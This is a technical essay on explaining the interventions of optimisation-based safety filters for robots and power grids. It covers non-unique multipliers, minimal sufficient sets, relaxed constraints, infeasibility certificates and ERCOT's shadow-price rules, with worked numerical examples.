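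An engineer could still name the learned constraint "spill", but that name describes what people looked for when they labelled the images, and the network may have learned something else. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested for this kind of mismatch with a simulated ball in a maze. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

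The filter braked the ball in front of the block, but the block was not the reason, because the filter also braked when the block was elsewhere. A second filter, with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, did much better, making the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs. Both filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but when the block caused the danger, the first accepted 15.3% and the second 2.9%.

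*AnySafe* (2025) partly addresses this problem by letting the user specify what to avoid with an image. The filter then treats latent states too similar to that image as failures. An explanation can at least show the image, although the user still has to guess which features of the scene made it too similar.

### Named concepts as rows

*CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) introduced contextual safety filtering, which names each learned constraint from the start. The method works on generators that turn a text command into a whole-body motion for a humanoid robot. Each rule combines an unsafe behaviour with whoever the rule protects, such as violently striking a child. The generator produces one example of the unsafe motion and one safe alternative. The difference between the two defines a direction in the space of motions, and the filter limits how far a new motion may go in that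 direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how this becomes a row. Let the safe example be (0, 0) and the unsafe one (3, 4). The direction from safe to unsafe, scaled to length one, is (0.6, 0.8), so the row is 0.6x + 0.8y ≤ 0. If the generator's current motion is (2, 1), the left side is 2, which is above the limit of 0. The filter subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and returns (0.8, −0.6), which lies exactly on the limit. The multiplier and the length of the push are both 2. Real motions have far more dimensions, but the program's dual has only one variable per active rule, and solving it takes less than 0.2 milliseconds for up to six rules.

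A separate component decides which rows the program includes. It compares the command with descriptions of unsafe behaviour, and the objects and people that the camera detects with those the rules protect. The filter includes the rule that protects people if a person is in view, even when the command sounds harmless, such as "Punch the wall". The same punch passes unchanged when only an object is present.

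Yang and colleagues tested six concepts on four generators, with 2,688 motion clips in total. The filter reduced dangerous events to 10% of the unfiltered rate on three generators and to 20% on the fourth. It included the intended rule in every unsafe case. Of the harmless motions, 88% to 100% either passed through or ended close to the chosen safe alternative. On a real humanoid robot, the filter blocked punches when a person was present and allowed one when only a pillar was there.

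These results are good evidence that the filter suppresses dangerous motion, but weaker evidence that its rows are named accurately. The benchmark counted fast, extended limb movements as dangerous without checking whether a person would describe the motion with the binding row's name. A row's name guarantees only that the row came from examples generated for that description. Some violent motions may not lie in the direction of a row named for violence, and some motions in that direction may not be violent. An unsafe command can also activate the context-sensitive rules as a group, so an active row whose name mentions a child does not prove that the camera saw one.

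The rows do not always account for the whole change either. On three of the four generators, whenever a rule is active, the filter also moves the motion 20% to 50% of the way towards the safe example. That part of the change has no row or multiplier, so an explanation should report it separately. The margins also have different units on each generator, so an operator cannot compare them across robots that use different generators.

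If the camera misses a person and the command sounds harmless, the program contains no row for that person. The solver's output then has no multiplier for the missing row, and nothing in it reveals the mistake.

### True of the program, false of the world

Suppose the robot's sensor places the wall at 3 metres when it is at 2. The true value of h is 1 metre, so the rule should have limited the robot to 0.5 metres per second, but the filter allows 1 metre per second. All four optimality conditions still hold, because they contain only the numbers that the filter used. An explanation can therefore correctly report that the wall row limited the approach to 1 metre per second, even though the robot exceeded the safe speed for its true distance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the things a safety filter needs besides correct optimisation.

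The barrier can be wrong. Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier, which an engineer writes down from the geometry, from a valid one, which always leaves the system an allowed action within its actuator limits. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. With α at 1 per second, the example's wall row would allow that speed with only 2 metres of room. The row would bind as soon as the robot came any closer, but the robot would still cross the minimum distance, because the row is written for a robot that can change its velocity instantly.

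Errors in a learned model are harder to notice because its predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model for a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Several existing latent filters reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle. One of them monitored disagreement among several predictions, which stayed low because all the predictions were wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal's filter compared each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The difference rose when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

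A similar check works for explanations. If the robot near the wall follows its command of 1 metre per second, h should fall from 2 to 1.9 metres in a tenth of a second. On a floor that makes it move 1.5 times as fast, h falls to 1.85. The robot is then approaching the wall at 1.5 metres per second, above the limit of 1 given in the explanation. An engineer can compare the predicted and measured values and see that the physical claim was wrong, even though the multipliers were correct.

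This comparison cannot detect a sensor that is always wrong by the same amount. If every reading is 1 metre too long, the predicted and measured distances shift together and their difference stays at zero. Only an independent measurement would reveal the error. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe a robot that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan before the wax overheated in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan in time in every trial. The colour images contained too little information about temperature, so a better explanation of the first filter's decisions would not have prevented the overheating.

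## When several sets of multipliers fit the same action

Even when every measurement is right, the multipliers may not be enough to explain why the filter changed an action. Suppose the robot, which is near the wall and the person, must also slow down for a doorway ahead and to one side. This adds the row 2u_x + u_y ≤ 2.5. The doorway row is the sum of the wall and person rows, so any velocity that satisfies those two also satisfies it, and the filtered action stays at (1, 0.5). There, the left side of the new row equals 2.5, so the row has zero slack.

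The multipliers are now less certain. The third optimality condition requires

λ_wall(1, 0) + λ_person(1, 1) + λ_doorway(2, 1) = (1, 0.5).

The old answer still works, with 0.5 for the wall, 0.5 for the person and 0 for the doorway. So does 0.5 for the doorway and 0 for the other two. In the same order, every mixture (0.5 − t, 0.5 − t, t) also works for t between 0 and 0.5. Two correct solvers could therefore return different multipliers, so that an engineer using one would name the wall and the person, while an engineer using the other would name only the doorway.

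### Why only the action is unique

The filtered action is unique because the objective is strictly convex. If two different allowed actions both minimized the objective, the action halfway between them would also be allowed and would give a lower value.

Unlike the filtered action, the multipliers may not be unique. They only have to be non-negative and satisfy Aᵀλ = H(u0 − u*), where A contains only the binding rows. If λ and λ′ both satisfy this equation, then Aᵀ(λ − λ′) = 0, so the entries of λ − λ′ are weights that make the rows' direction vectors, or normals, sum to zero. When the normals are linearly independent, the weights must all be zero, so λ = λ′. In the example, the wall's normal plus the person's minus the doorway's is zero, which is why the multipliers can shift. The problem is then degenerate, with one filtered action but many valid sets of multipliers.

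Three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent, so the guarantee fails whenever more rows bind than there are control inputs. Three unrelated limits rarely meet at one point, but a filter's rows are often related. For example, the 50 laser points on a flat wall would give 50 identical rows. Such duplicates matter little once an engineer groups them under one name, because every valid set of multipliers then identifies the same wall. The doorway is harder because different valid sets correspond to different physical reasons.

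### What different solvers return

The multipliers an engineer sees depend on the type of solver. An active-set solver keeps a working list of binding rows, usually with linearly independent normals. It tends to return a vertex, or corner, of the set of valid multipliers, and the order in which it adds rows can decide which one. A solver that starts with the largest violation adds the doorway row first, because the proposed action (2, 1) exceeds that limit by 2.5. Enforcing this row alone gives (1, 0.5), which satisfies every row, so the solver stops. A solver that follows list order adds the wall row, gets (1, 1), then adds the person row and also arrives at (1, 0.5).

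An interior-point solver approaches the solution from inside the allowed region and tends towards a central set of multipliers, the one with the largest product. Other solvers add a ridge term, a small penalty on the squared multipliers, which selects the set with the smallest sum of squares.

| Solver | Wall | Person | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-set, largest violation first | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
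| Active-set, list order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interior-point | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ridge term | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

All four sets satisfy the optimality conditions up to rounding, so an auditor who checks those conditions would accept any of them. The doorway's multiplier is smallest with the interior-point solver and largest with the ridge term.

None of these differences is evidence about causes, because the room, the sensor readings and the requirements are the same in every row of the table. The ridge term makes the multipliers repeatable, but it penalises large multipliers, so the result depends on the units of each constraint. If the doorway constraint were written in centimetres per second, the ridge term would attribute almost the whole correction to the doorway.

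### The range of each multiplier

A better record gives the lowest and highest values each multiplier can take. Trieschman and Amin (2026) developed this approach for electricity markets in *Structural Misalignment in Financial Transmission Rights*. Grid operators sell contracts that pay the difference in electricity price between two places, and they fund the payments from what they collect when power lines reach their limits. If the network model used to sell the contracts is less restrictive than the real network, the operator can owe more than it collects. In 2024 the Southwest Power Pool, an American grid operator, could fund only 83% of these payments.

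To find the constraints responsible, an operator needs multipliers, and these are rarely unique. The operator enforces each line's limit under many contingencies, which are hypothetical failures such as the loss of another line. Similar contingencies produce nearly identical rows. Trieschman and Amin therefore compute each multiplier's range and give each constraint one of three labels:

- *Definitely binding*: the lowest value is above zero.
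- *Degenerately binding*: the lowest value is zero and the highest is above zero.
- *Definitely slack*: the highest value is zero.

They prove that the labels do not depend on which multipliers the solver returned. They also show that the lowest value in the range is the rate at which the optimal value changes as the limit loosens, and the highest is the rate as it tightens. Their proof calls the optimal value a convex function of the limits when it is concave, but this error does not affect the result.

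The method carries over to a safety filter. Because the filtered action is unique, the right side of the balance equation is fixed, and the range of row i's multiplier comes from two small linear programs:

minimise λᵢ, then maximise λᵢ, subject to Aᵀλ = H(u0 − u*) and λ ≥ 0.

Each program has one variable per binding row and one equation per control input.

The two prices carry over as well. Write V(b) for the cost of the correction when the limits are b. For any change Δ in the limits, each valid set of multipliers gives a lower bound on the new cost:

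V(b + Δ) ≥ V(b) − λᵀΔ.

For small changes, the highest of these bounds gives the exact rate. If only row i changes, the highest bound comes from the smallest λᵢ when the row loosens and from the largest λᵢ when it tightens.

The table gives the ranges for the original proposal and for a slightly faster one, (2.2, 1), which leads to the same filtered action.

| Row | Range for (2, 1) | Label | Range for (2.2, 1) | Label |
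|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 0 to 0.5 | degenerately binding | 0.2 to 0.7 | definitely binding |
| person | 0 to 0.5 | degenerately binding | 0 to 0.5 | degenerately binding |
| doorway | 0 to 0.5 | degenerately binding | 0 to 0.5 | degenerately binding |
| side speed | 0 | definitely slack | 0 | definitely slack |

For the original proposal, loosening any one limit does not change the cost, because the other rows still hold the robot at (1, 0.5). Tightening any one of the three binding limits raises the cost. For example, lowering the doorway limit by 0.1 raises it from 0.625 to 0.676, a rate of 0.51, close to the predicted 0.5. A single multiplier for that limit could not give both this rate and the zero rate for loosening.

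If the lowest valid multiplier for a row is zero, some valid set of multipliers does not use that row, so the filtered action would stay the same however far that limit was loosened. A test that removes one row at a time would therefore find no cause for the original correction.

A range can also have no upper end. Suppose that, instead of the doorway, a vehicle behind the robot requires it to move forwards at 1 metre per second or more. The wall limits its forward speed to at most 1, so the two rows together allow only that speed. Adding the same amount to both multipliers leaves their combined push unchanged, so the wall's multiplier can be anything from 0.5 upwards and the vehicle's anything from 0. The infinite upper ends mean that tightening either limit, even slightly, would leave no allowed action.

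### Minimal sufficient sets

The ranges can be misleading because the multipliers vary together. Every row's range for (2, 1) includes zero, but the three multipliers cannot all be zero, because the filter corrected the action. The person's and the doorway's multipliers always add up to 0.5. Loosening both limits by 0.1 would let the robot move at (1, 0.6), but loosening only one would change nothing.

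Non-unique multipliers affect how to test a group of rows. One of Trieschman and Amin's theorems tests whether an extra contingency, which adds a row for every line, changes the outcome. As stated, the theorem requires one particular row in the group to have a positive multiplier in every valid set. Their proof needs only that every valid set has a positive multiplier for some row in the group, and this weaker condition is the right one. The person and doorway rows meet it together, even though neither is definitely binding. An engineer can test a group by solving one more linear program, which minimises the sum of the group's multipliers over all valid sets. If the minimum is above zero, the group as a whole is necessary for the correction.

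We can also describe the combinations by listing the minimal sufficient sets. A set of rows is sufficient if enforcing only those rows would give the same filtered action, and minimal if no row can be left out. For the proposal (2, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {doorway} and {wall, person}. For (2.2, 1), they are {wall, person} and {wall, doorway}. The wall appears in both sets for (2.2, 1), so it is definitely binding there.

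Each minimal sufficient set corresponds to one vertex of the set of valid multipliers, so an active-set solver usually finds one such set without extra work. Finding all of them can take much longer. If ten independent requirements each appear as two identical rows, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, all with the same physical meaning. Grouping identical rows first reduces these to one.

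For the original proposal, a faithful explanation would be "The doorway limit alone, or the wall and person limits together, would have produced this correction." One reason to prefer the second half is that the wall and person rows imply the doorway row, so the designer could delete the doorway row without changing the filtered action for any proposal, whereas {doorway} is sufficient only for some. But someone asking whether the robot respected the doorway limit would want to know that this limit was enough by itself. Which fact to report depends on what the reader needs, and that can't be determined from the multipliers.

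### Rows with zero slack and zero multiplier

A row is weakly active if it has zero slack and its multiplier is zero in every valid set. Suppose the robot's controller proposes (2, 0.5). The wall row alone changes this to (1, 0.5), where the person and doorway rows again have zero slack. The sideways speed has not changed, so the person's and doorway's multipliers must both be zero, and the wall's must be 1. The multipliers are unique even though the three normals are linearly dependent, which shows that linear independence, though sufficient for uniqueness, is not necessary.

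Trieschman and Amin's rule labels the person row "definitely slack", which is confusing because the row has zero slack. The label describes the row's multiplier, so an intervention record should store the row's slack separately.

The difference matters because any tightening of a weakly active row would change the action. Loosening the person limit would change nothing, but tightening it by 0.1 would lower the sideways speed from 0.5 to 0.4. The objective would rise only from 0.5 to 0.505, because it grows with the square of the change. Its initial rate of increase is therefore zero, and so is the multiplier. The general formula for the action's response to a limit also fails here, because loosening and tightening have different effects. An accurate explanation would be that the wall limit changed the action, and that the person limit did not change it but left no room for more sideways speed.

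### Jumps between time steps

An operator may see the explanation change abruptly while the robot moves smoothly. Sensor noise could easily move the doorway limit from 2.51 at one step to 2.49 at the next. At 2.51, the doorway row has a little slack, the filtered action is (1, 0.5), and only the wall and person rows have nonzero multipliers. At 2.49, the action is (0.996, 0.498), and only the doorway row has a nonzero multiplier. The two explanations share no rows, although the velocity has changed by less than half a centimetre per second.

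The multipliers are unique in both steps, so exact ranges would not reveal the near tie. One remedy is to treat every row with slack below a small tolerance as binding when computing the ranges. With a tolerance of 0.02, all three rows get a range of about 0 to 0.5 at both steps. The ends of the ranges are then no longer exact multipliers, but the labels stay the same across the two steps and correctly indicate a near tie. Slack depends on a row's units, so the engineer should scale the rows before choosing a single tolerance.

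*Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) collects the known conditions under which filtered actions vary smoothly with the state. The middle column of the table summarises its main results for filters whose rows and proposed actions also vary smoothly. The last column follows from the optimality conditions.

| Condition at the current state | Filtered action | Multipliers |
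|---|---|---|
| Binding normals independent, no weakly active rows | smooth | unique and smooth |
| Binding normals independent | changes at a bounded rate, may have kinks | unique, may have kinks |
| Some action satisfies every row with room to spare | continuous, but may change arbitrarily fast | may not be unique, and the solver's choice may jump |
| None of these | may jump | may grow without limit |

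The third condition is Slater's condition. In filters with a single control input, it is enough to guarantee a bounded rate of change.

*Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives two small examples of what can go wrong. In the first, the proposed action is (−2, 0) and the rows are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + xu₂ ≥ 1 + x, where x is the state. As x rises through zero, the filtered action jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 1). At x = 0 the two rows allow only actions with u₁ = 1, so no action satisfies both rows strictly. Large multipliers just above zero are a warning sign. At x = 0.01 they are 97 and 100, and the pushes (−97, 0) and (100, 1) almost cancel, leaving a correction of (3, 1).

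Their second example satisfies Slater's condition, so the action cannot jump. The proposed action is (0, 0), and the rows are u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂. With x₁ at 0.01, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.00005 moves the second input from 0 to 0.005, a hundred times as far. The same change raises the second row's multiplier from 0 to 0.5. An explanation could therefore change from one cause to two equal causes even though the action barely changes.

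Agrawal and colleagues also propose a filter that avoids both problems. It starts from an action known to be safe and keeps the filtered action inside a ball around it. The ball's radius is the distance to the nearest limit, so the ball crosses no limit. The filtered action then changes at a bounded rate, provided the safe action and the rows also change at bounded rates.

The explanation changes as well. If the robot's safe action is to stand still, the nearest limit is the wall, at a distance of 1. If the controller then proposes (0, 1.5), the original filter passes it unchanged, but the new filter reduces it to (0, 1). The wall row caused this correction by setting the ball's radius, even though the robot was not moving towards the wall. A faithful explanation must mention both the ball and the safe action at its centre.

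### One power line, several constraints

Redundant constraints have caused a practical dispute in Texas, where multipliers affect electricity prices. The grid operator, ERCOT, repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest way to run power plants without overloading lines. The multiplier of each line limit, called its shadow price, feeds into the electricity price at each location. If one line would overload under several contingencies, the problem can contain several constraints for that line, all requiring much the same change in power plant output.

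If the plants can satisfy the limit, identical rows share one price, and the split does not affect what anyone pays. If the plants cannot satisfy it, each row can reach its own price cap, and the charges add up. The Lower Colorado River Authority, an electricity supplier, argues in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) that the shadow prices can then become a "cost multiplier" with no perceived benefit. In September 2025 the supplier proposed a rule change, NPRR 1301, to limit the practice. Writing on the supplier's behalf in *NPRR Comments*, Holt (2025) explains that operators already choose by hand which of the flagged constraints to put into the program.

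The proposal applies when a line, or several lines in series, would carry at least 98% of its limit under more than one contingency. The shift factors, which measure how much each plant's output adds to the flow on the line, must also have the same sign; an earlier version required them to be nearly identical. Operators should then enforce only the constraint with the highest overload. Some market participants objected to dropping the "nearly identical" test, and one company wanted to keep constraints that the program could resolve, because removing them could affect dispatch and prices. ERCOT resisted making the rule mandatory, citing reliability. Reimers (2026), in *NPRR Comments*, supported the change on behalf of the independent market monitor and argued that operators could still enforce several similar constraints.

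On 15 September 2026, ERCOT's board recommended approving the proposal. The proposal's official record, ERCOT's *NPRR1301* (2025), lists it as pending before the Public Utility Commission of Texas. By early December it was no longer on ERCOT's list of pending requests, which suggests the commission has acted, but the record does not include a decision.

The robot example shows why matching signs are a weak test of redundancy. The wall, person and doorway rows have no negative coefficients. The proposal (2.2, 1) puts the wall row at 220% of its limit, the highest of any row. A filter that kept only this row would choose (1, 1), which breaks the person limit. Labelling rows after solving the full program avoids this problem because every requirement still restricts the action.

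## Relaxed constraints and problems with no solution

In every example so far, at least one action satisfied all the rows, but this is not guaranteed in practice. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a filter for electricity grids that must keep generator frequencies and voltages within set bands despite the limits of turbine valves and inverters. When staying within the bands would require exceeding those limits, the program has no solution. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that the filter then returns no input.

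When the constraints have no solution, engineers usually relax some of the rows. They replace a·u ≤ b with a·u ≤ b + δ, where the relaxation δ is zero or positive, and add a penalty on δ to the objective. Actuator limits normally stay hard because the motors cannot exceed them, so the safety rows have to be relaxed instead. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that relaxation guarantees a solution but not a safe one. In the experiments of *V-OCBF* (2025), which accounts for actuator limits when learning its barrier, the relaxation stayed close to zero. Large relaxations may be rare in a well-designed filter, but an investigator is likely to ask about the steps where they occur.

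### Quadratic penalties

Suppose the robot can only move forwards. Its controller proposes 2 metres per second, and the wall limit is 1. A hard filter would return 1, with a multiplier of 1. With a quadratic penalty of weight 9, the program becomes

minimise ½(u − 2)² + ½ · 9δ² subject to u ≤ 1 + δ.

The optimality conditions give λ = 2 − u and λ = 9δ. The relaxed constraint is active, so u = 1 + δ. Solving these equations gives a filtered action of u = 1.1, a violation of δ = 0.1 and a multiplier of λ = 0.9.

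The multiplier is always nine times the violation, so either can be computed from the other. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) derives the same relation for a controller that relaxes its goal-reaching constraint but keeps its safety constraints hard.

The multiplier still gives the rate at which loosening a limit lowers the objective, but the objective now includes the penalty as well as the correction. Loosening the wall limit lowers the whole objective at a rate of 0.9 and the correction term alone at a rate of 0.81. The row's slack is now −0.1, so software that identifies binding rows by zero slack would miss the only row that affected the action.

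A speed of 1 was available, so an explanation that says the robot had to exceed the limit at this step would be false. For a single row with overshoot r and penalty weight w, the violation is r / (1 + w aᵀH⁻¹a), which is positive for every finite weight. Raising the weight to 99 only reduces the violation to 0.01. The filter exceeded the limit because the penalty for a small violation added less to the objective than correcting the action further would have.

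Some filters change the penalty weight from step to step. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, built one for a simulated four-legged robot. Several neural networks estimate how safe an action is, and the more they disagree, the smaller the penalty for relaxing the constraint. With a penalty weight of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 between the networks, their formula gives the robot near the wall the same speed as before, 1.1. With a standard deviation of 2, the speed rises to 1.31. The violation triples to 0.31, but the multiplier falls from 0.9 to 0.69, so an engineer who used the multiplier to compare the severity of the two violations would rank them in the wrong order.

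### Linear penalties

A linear penalty charges a fixed price per unit of violation. With a price of 0.6, the program is

minimise ½(u − 2)² + 0.6δ subject to u ≤ 1 + δ and δ ≥ 0.

The row's multiplier cannot exceed 0.6, because beyond that point violating the constraint adds less to the objective than enforcing it. In the mechanical analogy, the fence gives way when the ball presses on it with a force of more than 0.6. The filtered action is 1.4, the violation is 0.4 and the multiplier is 0.6. The table compares the two penalties for several proposals.

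| Proposed speed | Violation, quadratic | Multiplier, quadratic | Violation, linear | Multiplier, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Under the linear penalty, proposals of 1.6 and 3 produce the same multiplier, even though the filter fully corrects the first and the second leaves the robot moving at more than twice the limit. Once the multiplier reaches the penalty, it no longer shows how severe the violation is.

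The linear penalty has an advantage in the first two rows, where it prevents violation altogether. This happens whenever the hard program has a solution and each penalty is at least as large as the corresponding multiplier in that program, as *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states. Engineers call such a penalty exact. For a proposal of 2, the hard multiplier is 1, so a penalty of 0.6 is too small and any penalty of 1 or more is enough.

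If the multipliers are not unique, it is enough for one valid set to be below the penalties. The original robot needs penalties of at least 0.5 on the wall and person rows. Adding the redundant doorway row lowers the requirement to 0.25 on each of the three rows, because the rows can share the push.

A designer has to choose the penalty before knowing which states the system will meet. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, explain that the penalty must be large enough for every state in which the hard program has a solution. They credit Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, with a procedure for finding a sufficient value, but the procedure requires listing every possible combination of active constraints. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control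 with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that if the penalty is made too large, the solver can no longer detect changes in the original objective.

A combined linear and quadratic penalty, like the one in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), keeps some of the benefits of each. With a linear weight of 0.6 and a quadratic weight of 9, the multiplier of a violated constraint is 0.6 + 9δ. A proposal that slightly exceeds the limit causes no violation, and once there is a violation, the multiplier grows with it. For the proposal of 2, the filtered action is 1.04 and the multiplier is 0.96.

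When a relaxed row is violated, the multipliers of other rows can change too. If the person row in the two-dimensional robot example stays hard and the wall row gets a linear penalty of 0.3, the filtered action moves from (1, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.4). The person row's multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though nothing about the person has changed, because the wall row's multiplier is capped at 0.3 and the person row has to supply more of the correction.

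### Price caps on the Texas grid

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses linear penalties of this kind in its dispatch program and publishes them as caps on shadow prices. According to its *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), a constraint whose shadow price reaches the cap "will be violated without further increases in the constraint Shadow Price". For limits that guard against the loss of another line, the cap is $4,500 per megawatt above 200 kilovolts, $3,500 from 100 to 200 kilovolts and $2,800 below that. For limits that apply without such a loss, the cap is $5,251 per megawatt.

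The caps limit how much the program will spend to relieve a line. Suppose it can do so only by raising the output of one plant and lowering that of another, and their shift factors differ by 2 percentage points. Moving one megawatt of generation between them then relieves the line by 0.02 megawatts. At a cap of $2,800, the program will make this shift if the plants' prices differ by up to $56 per megawatt-hour, and will leave the line overloaded if they differ by more.

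Higher caps would allow more relief, but ERCOT says it limits them because they could also lead to very high congestion charges. Using a $2,000 offer in the same situation would require a cap of $100,000. If the overload still persisted, that one constraint would add a congestion charge of $50,000 per megawatt-hour at some locations.

ERCOT has a separate rule for constraints that the dispatch repeatedly fails to resolve. A constraint qualifies if its violation lasts more than two consecutive hours on more than four consecutive days, or more than 20 hours in any 30 days. ERCOT then recalculates the cap on its shadow price, which can be lower than the ordinary cap but never higher. It reviews these constraints every year. ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) lists nine that remained irresolvable from 1 January 2026 and none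 that had become resolvable. Five of the nine have caps below the ordinary level, including a 138-kilovolt line from Morgan Creek with a cap of $2,000 instead of $3,500.

A chronically overloaded line can therefore have a lower shadow price than a line that exactly meets its limit, so ranking lines by shadow price alone could put them in the wrong order. Safety filters with linear penalties have the same problem. An engineer should therefore record each relaxed row's violation and multiplier, along with the penalty used at that step.

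### Proving that no action is allowed

A filter with hard constraints needs a different kind of explanation when those constraints conflict. In the earlier example, the vehicle behind the robot required a forward speed of at least 1. If that vehicle speeds up, it might require a speed of at least 2 while the wall still limits the robot to 1. In the usual form, these constraints are u ≤ 1 and −u ≤ −2.

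Adding the two rows gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. A certificate of infeasibility generalises this argument. It is a list of weights y, one per row, with

y ≥ 0, Aᵀy = 0 and b·y < 0.

If some action u satisfied every row, multiplying the rows by their weights and adding them would give 0 = yᵀAu ≤ b·y, which is impossible because b·y is negative. Here y = (1, 1) works, since the coefficients of u cancel and b·y = 1 − 2 = −1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a certificate exists whenever no action is allowed. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use this lemma in *Structure, Feasibility, and Explicit Safety Filters for Linear Systems* to work out in which states a filter has a solution.

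Multiplying all the weights in a certificate by 10 gives another valid certificate, so the weights are not shadow prices. They can still be used to measure the conflict, because for any action, the weighted sum of the violations is at least −b·y. In this example, the robot must break the two limits by at least 1 metre per second in total, however the filter divides the violation between them.

Mousavi and colleagues also identify cases that need no general solver. When all the rows point along the same line, as they do here, comparing the highest lower bound with the lowest upper bound identifies the two conflicting rows. Linearly independent rows can never conflict if the inputs are unlimited, because only all-zero weights satisfy Aᵀy = 0, but they can conflict when the actuators have limits.

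### Which requirements conflict

A certificate can include more rows than an explanation needs. Suppose a wet floor also limits the robot's speed to 1.2. The weights 0.5 for the wall, 0.5 for the floor and 1 for the vehicle form a valid certificate, but the wall and the vehicle conflict even without the floor.

A smallest conflicting subset is a set of rows that no action can satisfy together, but removing any one row would let some action satisfy the rest. This example has two such subsets, {wall, vehicle} and {floor, vehicle}. An engineer can find one by removing each row in turn and checking whether the remaining rows still conflict. If they do, the row stays out; if not, it goes back in. The rows left at the end form a smallest conflicting subset. Trying the floor first gives {wall, vehicle}, which supports a simple explanation: "The wall limit and the speed required by the vehicle behind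 cannot both be met."

This sentence is true, but removing the wall limit would not solve the problem, because the floor limit would still conflict with the vehicle. As with minimal sufficient sets, the order of the search determines which subset the engineer sees first.

Some conflicts involve three rows. Suppose the person row still requires u_x + u_y ≤ 1.5, and two other rows require a forward speed of at least 1 and a sideways speed of at least 1. Any two of these rows are compatible, but all three together are not, so an explanation that blamed only two would be wrong. A smallest conflicting subset has at most one more row than there are control inputs, which keeps these subsets fairly short.

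A conflict between rows does not prove that a collision is unavoidable. The wall limit depends on the rate setting α, and doubling α would raise the limit to 2, letting the robot satisfy both rows. An accurate explanation would therefore attribute the conflict to the requirements as the designer wrote them.

Relaxing conflicting rows can hide the conflict. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 2, and the filter puts a linear penalty of 5 on both the wall and vehicle rows. Any speed between 1 and 2 breaks the limits by 1 in total, so the filter returns the one closest to the proposal, which is 2. The correction is zero, so a log of interventions alone would omit this step, even though the robot exceeded the wall limit by 1 metre per second. With quadratic penalties of weight 9, the filter would return about 1.53 and split the violation almost evenly between the two rows. According to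 *A Parallel Vector-form LDL⊤ Decomposition for Accelerating Execution-time-certified ℓ1-penalty Soft-constrained MPC* (2024), an advantage of linear penalties is that they tend to leave fewer constraints violated.

### When a backup controller takes over

When the program has no solution, a designer can switch to a backup controller instead of relaxing rows. Suppose the robot's backup is to stop. A speed of 0 satisfies the wall row with slack 1 but violates the vehicle row by 2, which is twice the smallest possible total violation. Stopping may still be the right choice if the designer considers being hit from behind at low speed less harmful than approaching the wall.

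The solver has no multipliers for this action because no optimal solution exists. An engineer can explain why the backup took over by naming the conflicting constraints, and why it stopped by citing the backup's rule. Saying that the wall limit reduced the speed from 2 to 0 would be false, since the wall constraint allowed a speed of 1. Checking the constraints at the backup's action shows which ones it met, but not why the backup took that action.

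The reason for the switch also needs checking, because a solver can run out of time or hit a numerical error even when an allowed action exists. A valid certificate proves that no allowed action existed, and anyone with A, b and y can verify it by arithmetic. Without a certificate, an engineer can say only that the solver found no action in time.

Ju and colleagues note that recovery policies add controllers and switching logic. If the logic keeps the backup controller active for a minimum time, the robot may remain stopped after the original conflict has disappeared. In that case, the conflict caused the stop, but the timer is keeping the robot from moving.

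ERCOT relies partly on human operators where a safety filter might use a backup controller. When a constraint's shadow price reaches its cap and the constraint remains violated, operators can reroute power by switching lines, start additional plants or plan to cut off some customers. The shadow price does not show which of these actions they chose.

### Strict priorities

Some designers rank the requirements instead. Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, tested this on a four-legged robot walking through regions with different levels of danger. Their filter always enforces the most important safety row and solves a series of programs that relax the others in order of importance. The lower levels still depend on weights that balance relaxation against departure from the proposed action. The robot's behaviour was so sensitive to these weights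 that Lee and colleagues developed a sampling method to choose them.

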